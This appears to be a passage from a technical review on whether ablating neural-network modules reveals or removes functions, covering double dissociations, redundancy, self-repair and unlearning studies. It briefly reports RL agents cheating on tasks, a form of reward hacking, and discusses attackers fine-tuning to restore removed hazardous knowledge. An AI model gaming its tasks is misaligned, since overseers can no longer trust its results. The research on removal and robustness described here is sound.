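Even a crossover relies on an assumption about how damage affects performance. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, point out that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They propose a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another. For example, random damage might lower performance on tasks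 A and B from 100% to 90%, while ablating module 1 gives 40% on A and 95% on B, and ablating module 2 gives the reverse. They returned to the problem in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

*Beyond Existence*, a commentary by Kadlec and van Rooij in the same journal issue, explains that the inference assumes performance on each task always moves in one direction as the underlying process improves. Under that assumption, if both tasks depend on one process, performance on them must always move together or always in opposite directions, so a reversed association rules out a single process. But if improving a process can help a task up to a point and then hurt it, the conclusion no longer follows.

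The two processes also need not be independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a case in which the first process fully determines the second, as p₂ = −p₁², and performance on one task is p₁ + p₂. As p₁ increases, performance on that task rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If performance on the other task simply rises with p₁, the two change in the same direction at first and then in opposite directions.

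The assumption that damage never helps is doubtful for neural networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ablated each neuron of a 19-neuron network that plays Space Invaders. Removing either of two neurons raised the network's score.

### Selective damage without a dedicated part

The best-known counterexample to the inference from selective ablation to modularity is the word-reading network in Plaut (1995), *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. The network maps the letters of 40 words to their meanings through a hidden layer, then maps the meanings to pronunciations. Extra "clean-up" units help it settle on the right meaning. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract ones.

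Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly harmed abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly harmed concrete ones. Two patients show the same contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, whereas PW read 13% and 67%. Concrete words, which have richer meanings, make more use of the clean-up units, and abstract words depend more on the direct connections, but neither part of the network is dedicated to one kind of word.

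Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the two sites contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so the dispute is largely about whether to call them modules. Bullinaria also warns that single neurons can act as modules in small networks, so removing one can cause a large, arbitrary loss that looks selective. Bullinaria and Chater had earlier found that such double dissociations became single ones as the networks grew, with regular items surviving damage better than irregular ones. Avoiding the artefact can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden neurons as the task needs. Plaut's hidden layers had 10 units each and those in the agents of Soligo and colleagues had 32, so the caution applies to both.

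Larger networks can also produce double dissociations without having modules. Items that appear often in training survive damage better, which can offset the disadvantage of being irregular. Bullinaria concludes that global damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones.

Plaut's result depends on partial damage. Every word has to pass through the connections from the letters, so cutting all of them would destroy reading altogether. A developer who plans to delete a whole module can avoid this problem by ablating all of it, but the problem returns if the proposed module is only part of the machinery that the tasks need. Suppose that tasks A and B both need parts M1 and M2, and that losing half of M1 lowers the score on A by 60 points and on B by 10, while losing half of M2 does the reverse. If a method identifies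 only those halves as modules, ablating them will show a strong double dissociation, even though deleting all of M1 or all of M2 would destroy both tasks. In the 46-task study of language models, selectivity also fell as the researchers ablated more neurons.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raise a different objection by applying the method to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor used in early Atari consoles, forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They found that 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for just one. Nearly all the rest made no difference.

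The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that happen to matter for one game and not another. Jonas and Kording therefore call the apparent finding of separate Donkey Kong and Space Invaders transistors "grossly misleading". *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* similarly uses lesions to a simple electrical system to argue that double dissociations typically fail to reveal which modules a system has.

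Three games is also a very small sample. Suppose that each of a processor's transistors is needed by one game in five, chosen at random. The chance that exactly one of the three games needs a given transistor is 3 × 0.2 × 0.8² = 38%, and the chance that none does is 51%. Many general-purpose parts would therefore look specific to one game or unused.

This objection applies to a developer as well. Deleting a "Donkey Kong transistor" removes Donkey Kong and leaves the other two games running, but it would probably also break games that nobody tested. An ablation specificity score is valid only for the tasks in the damage matrix, and a language model has far more abilities than any such matrix includes.

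### Parts that back each other up

Ablation can also miss a function. If two modules hold copies of the same function, the network loses it only when both are ablated. A damage matrix with one row per module would show no loss from ablating either module, and a researcher might conclude that neither performs the function.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested how well ablation reveals such relations by building networks with known parts. Each network has 24 components. Two are neutral and do nothing, and the other 22 fill five roles:

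- Three critical components each make a large contribution of their own.
- Three redundant pairs each do a job that either member can do alone.
- Three complementary pairs each do a job that needs both members.
- Two replaceable components each have an idle duplicate that can take over if someone switches it in.
- Three peripheral components contribute very little.

The damage C from an ablation is the average squared change in the network's output probability, divided by the variance of that probability in the intact network. For a pair of components i and j, the interaction is

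$$J(i,j)=C(\{i,j\})-C(\{i\})-C(\{j\})$$

J is positive for a redundant pair, because removing both parts does much more harm than the two single removals added together. It is negative for a complementary pair, because removing either part alone already destroys the function.

In each of 20 networks, Tomaszewski ablated all 24 components singly and 56 of the 276 possible pairs, and tried eight substitutions of one component for another. A regression model then predicted the effects of held-out ablations, which always included one redundant pair and one complementary pair. Single ablations were enough to rank the critical components first, but the size of the weights was also enough.

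For redundancy, Tomaszewski ranked all 276 pairs and measured average precision, which is 1 if the three true pairs come first. Adding up single ablations scored 0.011, the chance level. The model that also used pair ablations scored 0.54 and gave the interaction the correct sign in 58 of 60 cases. For complementary pairs, it scored only 0.016 and got the sign right in 18% of cases.

The failure on complementary pairs is one of prediction. Tomaszewski had checked beforehand that the planted relations held in every network, so ablating a complementary pair directly would reveal its negative interaction. Single ablations can't identify the relation, because removing either member of the pair causes damage, as removing a critical component does. Simple addition still predicted better overall, because most components don't interact. Its average error on unseen pairs was 0.004, against 0.027 for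 the model. On the interacting cases that Tomaszewski had deliberately held back, its error rose to 0.054, against 0.028 for the model.

Trained language models have interactions of this kind too. Researchers often choose a set to ablate by scoring components one at a time. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that the effect of ablating a set includes interactions among every pair and larger subset in it, so the individual scores need not predict it. Ablations in GPT-2-small confirm one such interaction. Ablating pairs can still miss interactions among three components, because a function with three copies survives the loss of any two.

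### Averaging over many lesions

Fakhar and Hilgetag's network is an example of how a single lesion can mislead. The network scores 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection, yet removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections had little effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for doing nothing, and it has an inhibitory connection to itself. Without that connection, input from another neuron raises neuron 0's output above those for the other actions, and the player freezes. Cutting that input as well restores the score. Neuroscientists call this kind of recovery the Sprague effect, after a finding in cats. The self-connection is necessary only because the other neuron's input would otherwise interfere.

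To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine adding a network's components one at a time in a random order and recording how much the score changes when component i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\right]$$

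Here N is the number of components, S_i is the set of components already present when i arrives, and v is the network's performance with only a given set of components working. The components' values add up to the intact network's performance. Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated these values from 1,000 sampled orders. Neuron 0 had the highest value, and the neuron whose input could overdrive neuron 0 had a negative value.

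*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* uses an orchestra as an analogy. Removing one violinist makes little difference because the others cover the part, so each string player has a small value, but the values of the whole string section can add up to a lot.

Shapley values give credit to redundant components, but they don't predict what a deletion will do. The table shows three possible relations between components A and B, which together perform one task worth 1.

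| Relation | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | J | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of each other | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Both needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Each does half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value is 0.5 in all three cases, but deleting A causes no loss of performance in the first, a complete loss in the second and a loss of half in the third. This is because the Shapley value averages over networks that have already lost other parts, whereas a developer deletes a module from an intact network. The damage matrix better measures the effect of that deletion, as long as it includes joint ablations. Fakhar and Hilgetag also computed interactions between pairs of connections, which distinguish these cases.

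The main obstacle is the number of ablations required. A network with 19 neurons has 524,288 possible sets of surviving neurons, and each additional neuron doubles that number. If clustering divides a network into 12 modules, the number Filan and colleagues used, there are only 4,096 combinations of modules, so a researcher could test them all. This would use a structural score to limit the search without assuming that each cluster has its own function.

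### Compensation in later layers

In language models, later components often seem to make up for an ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* describes this for attention layers and finds it even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) confirmed it for single attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text. The repair was generally incomplete but varied widely between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the original effect. An average loss can therefore hide prompts on which the function survived. If repair fully preserves the function on half of the prompts and the function is lost entirely on the other half, the average loss is 50%, the same as if half of the function were lost on every prompt.

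The repair may need no change in how later components work. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Together they add 10 − 4 = 6 to the score. Ablating the head removes both the 10 and the −4, so the score falls by 6. The neuron still follows the same rule, but a researcher who expected a loss of 10 would think it had changed to make up the other 4.

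Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair generally works this way. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the difference between the verdicts. They then set those neurons to a series of values along the line between their activity on the two statements. A dose λ of 1 leaves a neuron as it was, 0 puts it halfway, and −1 gives it the activity for the opposite statement. If later components switch on only after the signal is lost, their contribution should stay flat and then jump. If they always oppose the signal in proportion, it should follow a straight line:

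$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

E is how much the later component supports the correct verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the ablated neurons, and γ is the strength of the component's link to those neurons. A negative γ means the component counteracts the signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the effects at 0.5 and −0.5, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

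The components were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may be different in other components. The linear relationship also breaks down at doses beyond −1. Within the normal range, though, the results favour constant opposition over a backup that switches on.

Which explanation is right matters to a scientist who wants to know what the head contributes, but a developer can rely on the total loss of 6 either way. If the network compensates for a deletion and still performs the task, that deletion did not remove the task, and a structural score that predicted it would was wrong.

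### Values outside the normal range

An ablation can also damage a task that the ablated neuron never affects in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activity h is always 8 or 10, equally often, and task A depends on which. A second neuron, which feeds task B, outputs max(0, 5 − h), so in normal use its output is always 0. Zero ablation sets h to 0, which raises the second neuron's output to 5 and damages task B. Mean ablation sets h to 9, which removes the information task A needs but doesn't affect task B. The first neuron is therefore specific to task A under mean ablation but not under zero ablation.

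If a neuron's activity is always 0 or 10, replacing it with its average of 5 gives later neurons a value they never normally receive, and they may respond unpredictably. Resample ablation avoids this for a single neuron by using its activity on another input, but replacing several neurons independently can produce combinations of values that never normally occur.

### How far better controls help

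Comparing a module with random groups of the same size, as Hod and colleagues did, exposes the artefacts of difficulty and size. In the pool of 100 neurons, removing any random 70 would do the same damage as removing the large module. For small networks, Bullinaria suggests checking that no single connection or neuron supplies a large share of an output's total. Neither control detects copies, because a module with an intact copy elsewhere looks no more important than a random group.

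Using several replacement values helps with the problem of unnatural activity. If the damage is selective under zero, mean and counterfactual ablation, as the 46-task study found, no single value is likely to be responsible. The three methods can still give different estimates of how much of the task is lost. Graded ablation is more informative because it shows how performance changes as activity is moved toward each value. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, mean and resample ablation are all doses on the same scale, but the data, not the researcher, determine the size of each dose.

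Testing whether a component is necessary and whether it is sufficient can reveal copies. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score a language model's answers, offers both tests. The first puts activity from a corrupted input into a normal run to test whether the component is necessary. The second puts normal activity into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A redundant component fails the first test and passes the second, so a researcher can find it without knowing where its copy is. But if a function is spread over many parts that all need one another, restoring any one of them does not restore the function, and a researcher has to test them together. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) removes and restores a set of attention heads together, so its scores include interactions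 within the set.

The microprocessor objection still applies after all of these controls, because they improve the measurement of each entry in the damage matrix but can't add columns for untested tasks. Testing a wider range of tasks reduces the risk but can't eliminate it. Ablation specificity is therefore a sound standard for judging whether a score predicts removability on a stated list of tasks, but it is weak evidence that a network has a mechanism dedicated to each task.

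Ablating a component can also disable a function without removing it from the network. Ablating one of Tomaszewski's replaceable components produces a loss in the damage matrix, but an idle duplicate remains, and switching it in restores the function without any training.

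## Whether ablating a module removes the function for good

Even if a developer deletes a module and no idle duplicate remains, the function may return after a little more training. A large drop in performance right after ablation is therefore not enough to show that the function is gone for good, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

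Deletions with the same damage matrix can differ in how easily the network relearns the function. Suppose a developer wants the six-neuron network to stop computing y1 = x1 + x2 and deletes only the weight from h1 to y1. The output y1 is then always 0, so the loss is 1.5 on y1 and 0 on y2, the same as after zero ablation of h1. But h1 still adds x1 and x2, so a single training example, such as inputs 1 and 0 with the answer 1, determines the missing weight. If the developer also deletes the two weights into h1, the damage matrix stays the same, but that example no longer determines how y1 depends on x2. Relearning the sum then takes at least two examples, as many as a network that never learned the task would need.

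A stricter test of removal has four steps:

1. Delete the module.
2. Measure how much worse the network does on the target function and on everything else.
3. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on examples of the target function, and record what recovery costs.
4. Do the same with a network that never trained on the target, and compare the costs.

Relearning can be measured by the number of examples or training steps needed to regain the original performance, or by the performance regained after a fixed amount of training. Step 4 matters because any network can learn a function it never had, given enough examples. The comparison network is usually trained from scratch on data that leaves out the target, a method called data filtering. Step 2 matters too, because a network with general damage may also relearn slowly.

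### Hidden information

Much of the evidence on recovery comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish deleting information from making it harder to reach. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method U deletes the answer Y from the weights θ if

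$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

where I is mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divide them into five parts. After unlearning all five, they fine-tune the model on four parts and test it on the fifth. Any facts it recovers from the fifth part must have been in the weights all along, since the fine-tuning didn't teach them.

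They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter language model. One method pushes the model to do worse on the target text, one trains it on wrong answers, and the third, representation misdirection (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activity on the target text. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other questions fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate was the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts the model had learned in its original training, this rate was at least 88% for every method. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other questions fell to 25%, fine-tuning still brought back most of the dates.

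The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. This is close to complete deletion, because guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same procedure. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, experiments that teach a model something new and then remove it will make removal look easier than it is.

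If the test fails to recover the facts, they may still be in the model, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of it, and fine-tuning on some facts would then not expose the rest. The test also works only for knowledge that divides into independent pieces. Coding ability doesn't, since practice on some programs teaches a model to write others. For whole abilities, a researcher has to compare the model with one that never learned them instead.

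Some interventions don't change a model's weights. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, notes that methods such as editing a model's activity while it runs may suppress its outputs but leave the underlying representation intact. Most of the ablations in earlier sections also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights can undo them without training. A developer who wants to remove a function permanently has to delete the relevant weights.

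### Pruning neurons from ordinary language models

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) deleted neurons from language models to try to remove the ability to predict computer code while keeping the ability to predict other text. The models had not been trained with removal in mind. For each feedforward neuron, they divided its average absolute activity on code by its average absolute activity on general text. They deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios, recalculated the ratios in case other parts of the model had compensated, and repeated the process.

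The damage was only partly selective. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. When accuracy on general text fell by 5%, accuracy on code fell by only about 35%. A developer would therefore have to leave most of the coding ability in place or accept considerable damage to general text performance. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, which fits the finding that related abilities share neurons.

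Pruning worked better on narrower targets. In an image classifier trained on 100 classes, pruning lowered accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero and accuracy on the other classes from 89.8% to 89.4%. In GPT-2-large, pruning cut the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and slightly reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

Pruning separated performance on code from performance on general text more cleanly in models trained with dropout. The largest gap between the accuracy lost on each during pruning was 59.6 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, which used dropout, and 46.2 points in a similar-sized Pythia model, which did not. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the reverse, because dropout encourages redundancy. Lange and colleagues found that dropout raises Q, so a higher score and easier removal may go together here. But the language models also differ in other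 ways, such as their activation functions, and nobody measured their Q.

Pochinkov and Schoots did not run a recovery test because retraining large models is expensive. They hypothesize that deleting neurons is more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. However, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite a study that suggests otherwise, in which language models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly.

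### Deciding in advance where a function goes

Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models relearn quickly because it is very hard, after training, to find exactly the right parts to remove, so they choose the parts before training instead. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each weight, which measures how changing that weight would affect the model's error on an example, and uses it to update the weight. Their method, gradient routing, multiplies some gradients by a number that depends on the example. If the number is 0 everywhere outside a chosen region, the example updates only that region, but the whole network still helps to make every prediction.

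Their main test targeted children's stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up a fifth of the training data. They added 64 feedforward neurons to each of the first five layers of a 28-million-parameter model. For words typical of the target stories, they routed learning to the new neurons by letting those learn normally and reversing the updates to the original neurons in the same layers. After training, they deleted the new neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on 64 other stories to repair general damage. A control model with the same extra neurons but no routing lost almost nothing when they deleted the neurons, so the routing caused the effect.

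The recovery test consisted of fine-tuning on 64 forest stories and recording the lowest prediction loss (the model's average error in predicting the next word) on new ones. Right after unlearning, RMU had the highest loss on forest stories, above even a model trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the methods: most of RMU's effect disappeared, and the filtered model was the most resistant to relearning.

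Gradient routing also left a higher loss than RMU after fine-tuning, but the routed model was worse in general. Once Cloud and colleagues corrected for this, the two methods resisted fine-tuning equally well. When they labelled only some of the forest stories as targets, as a developer with imperfect labels would, gradient routing beat every other method, including data filtering. However, it did more damage to performance on the other stories.

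Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. Training on labelled stories creates useful features in the new neurons, and these features also help predict unlabelled forest stories. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same features.

A competing method shows why absorption matters. It gives forest stories and other stories separate feedforward blocks, only one of which runs at a time, and deletes the forest block after training. Despite this separation, deleting the block lowered the loss on forest stories instead of raising it, unless the researchers had labelled every forest story. The remaining block had learned from the unlabelled stories and had also trained on far more text.

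The same paper applies gradient routing to a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, where the immediate damage was not selective. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 feedforward neurons in each of the first eight layers. They deleted those neurons, then fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps and then on two virology examples for 20 steps. The table shows how much the prediction loss rose above its original level.

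| Text | After deletion | After both rounds of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| General | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone hurt general text more than virology, so the ablation specificity was negative. Selectivity appeared only after fine-tuning. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the measurement lowered it only from +0.182 to +0.171, so it did not come just from those words. But the fine-tuning used a broad sample of general text and only two virology examples, which would favour recovery on general text regardless of where the network had stored the knowledge. Without a model trained on filtered data for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining gap reflects removal.

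### Masking the weights themselves

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter and the recovery test more informative. The earlier method masked gradients at the outputs of neurons, so some weights outside the chosen region still learned from the target. Selective gradient masking directly blocks updates from the target to all weights outside the region. It also switches the region off while training on some of the other text, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

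Researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The region to be removed was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer. For comparison, they trained one model without biology articles (weak filtering) and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (strict filtering).

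To make losses comparable, they converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 40% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 40% less training. On biology, the penalty was 99% for gradient masking, compared with 95% and 96% for the filtered models. The next table shows the penalties on other topics and how much biology text each model needed in fine-tuning to match an ordinary model on biology.

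| Method | Penalty, related topics | Penalty, general knowledge | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filtering | 7% | −10% | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filtering | 67% | −15% | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 92 million tokens |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The negative penalties arise because the filtered models spent the time saved on biology learning other topics.

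Recovering biology knowledge after gradient masking took as much training as teaching biology to a model that had seen almost none of it. The Wikipedia data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The masked model needed about two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the model unlearned with RMU needed about a tenth. By this measure, RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

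Since the masked model was slightly worse on general knowledge, its slow recovery might have reflected general damage. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when they were as bad on general knowledge as the masked model, and repeated the test. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. But its loss fell faster at the start, which they take as a sign that some of the biology knowledge was only superficially erased.

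Deleting the region removed more than one function, since it also damaged related topics. The masked model's penalty on medicine, chemistry and environmental science was 38%, compared with 7% from leaving out biology articles. Some of this damage may be unavoidable, because these topics contain biology, and strict filtering did worse.

Even before deletion, the masked model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it had never learned much biology for ablation to remove. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, which let biology text update some shared weights. Its penalty rose from 30% before deletion to 88% after, so it is a better example of a model losing a function it had. However, the recovery test used the stricter version.

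Like Cloud and colleagues, they tested what happens when labels miss some of the target. For a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

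### Several removable modules in one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several functions at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They aim to train a single model and give different users versions with different abilities. They add a small module for each restricted subject beside the main feedforward block in each layer. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module, but updates the rest of the model only some of the time. Updating the rest more often makes the model better at the subject but makes the module harder to remove cleanly.

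The compute ratio measures performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a model trained on children's stories, four of 48 topics had their own modules. One version of the model kept the module for stories about aliens but had the module for stories about deadlines deleted. Its ratio was 0.99 on aliens and 0.61 on deadlines. A model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, because a model can learn much of what it needs to predict them from other stories. Complete removal therefore means a ratio of about 0.65, not 0, and without this comparison a score of 0.61 would look like a failed removal.

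A more realistic model, with 800 million parameters, had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned it on about half a million tokens from each deleted subject. It resisted recovery of the deleted abilities about as well as filtered models did, and much better than models that had undergone unlearning after training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the loss of these abilities grew with size and stayed close to that of filtered models.

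These results are the best evidence so far that a developer can build removable functions into a language model. But half a million tokens is little data next to the 92 million that Shilov and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability even from filtered models. Both studies measure how well a model predicts text on a subject, which is only a proxy for whether it could help someone do harm.

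Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same approach on a behaviour instead of a subject. They routed detected cases of cheating on a task to extra neurons. Deleting those neurons nearly eliminated cheating while preserving the gains on the task.

### Experts that can be left out

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) separate the modules more completely in *FlexOlmo*. They first train a model on public text. Each owner of private data then trains a copy of this model's feedforward layers, called an expert, on that data alone, while the public model's weights stay fixed. The finished model combines the public expert with seven others, for subjects such as news, mathematics and code, and a router picks which experts process each token.

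An expert can then be left out by not loading it. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. They did not need fine-tuning to establish that the news data were gone, because no other expert had trained on them. The remaining model never saw those data, so recovering the lost ability should take as much training as it would for any model trained without them.

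This guarantee covers data, but a developer may care about the function. The public model scored 76.0 on writing news even without the news expert, and the full model scored 80.7, so leaving out the expert can remove only the 4.7-point improvement. Coding is more worrying because the mathematics expert scored 15.8 on coding tests without training on the code collection, compared with 21.0 for the code expert and 1.1 for the public model. A developer who left out the code expert to stop the model from writing programs would probably leave much of that ability intact, because modules trained on separate data can still learn the same function.

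### The untested link to structural scores

None of these studies tests whether a better Q or n-cut predicts that a function will stay removed. Deeb and Roger studied unlearning methods that have no modules to score. Pochinkov and Schoots ranked neurons by their activity. Gradient routing, its successors and FlexOlmo set the location of each module before training, so they don't need to search for modules. Golechha and colleagues did raise a structural score during training, but they tested specialization, not recovery.

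The models of Roland and colleagues would suit such a test. A researcher could train several copies with identical wiring, varying only how often text on a restricted subject updates the rest of the model, then compute Q and n-cut from the weights, delete each module, and measure recovery against a filtered model. A score that only counts connections would be the same for every copy, even if the copies recovered differently. A score based on the size of the weights might do better, but it would have to detect what the main blocks had learned about the subject, which might not affect the connections between modules.
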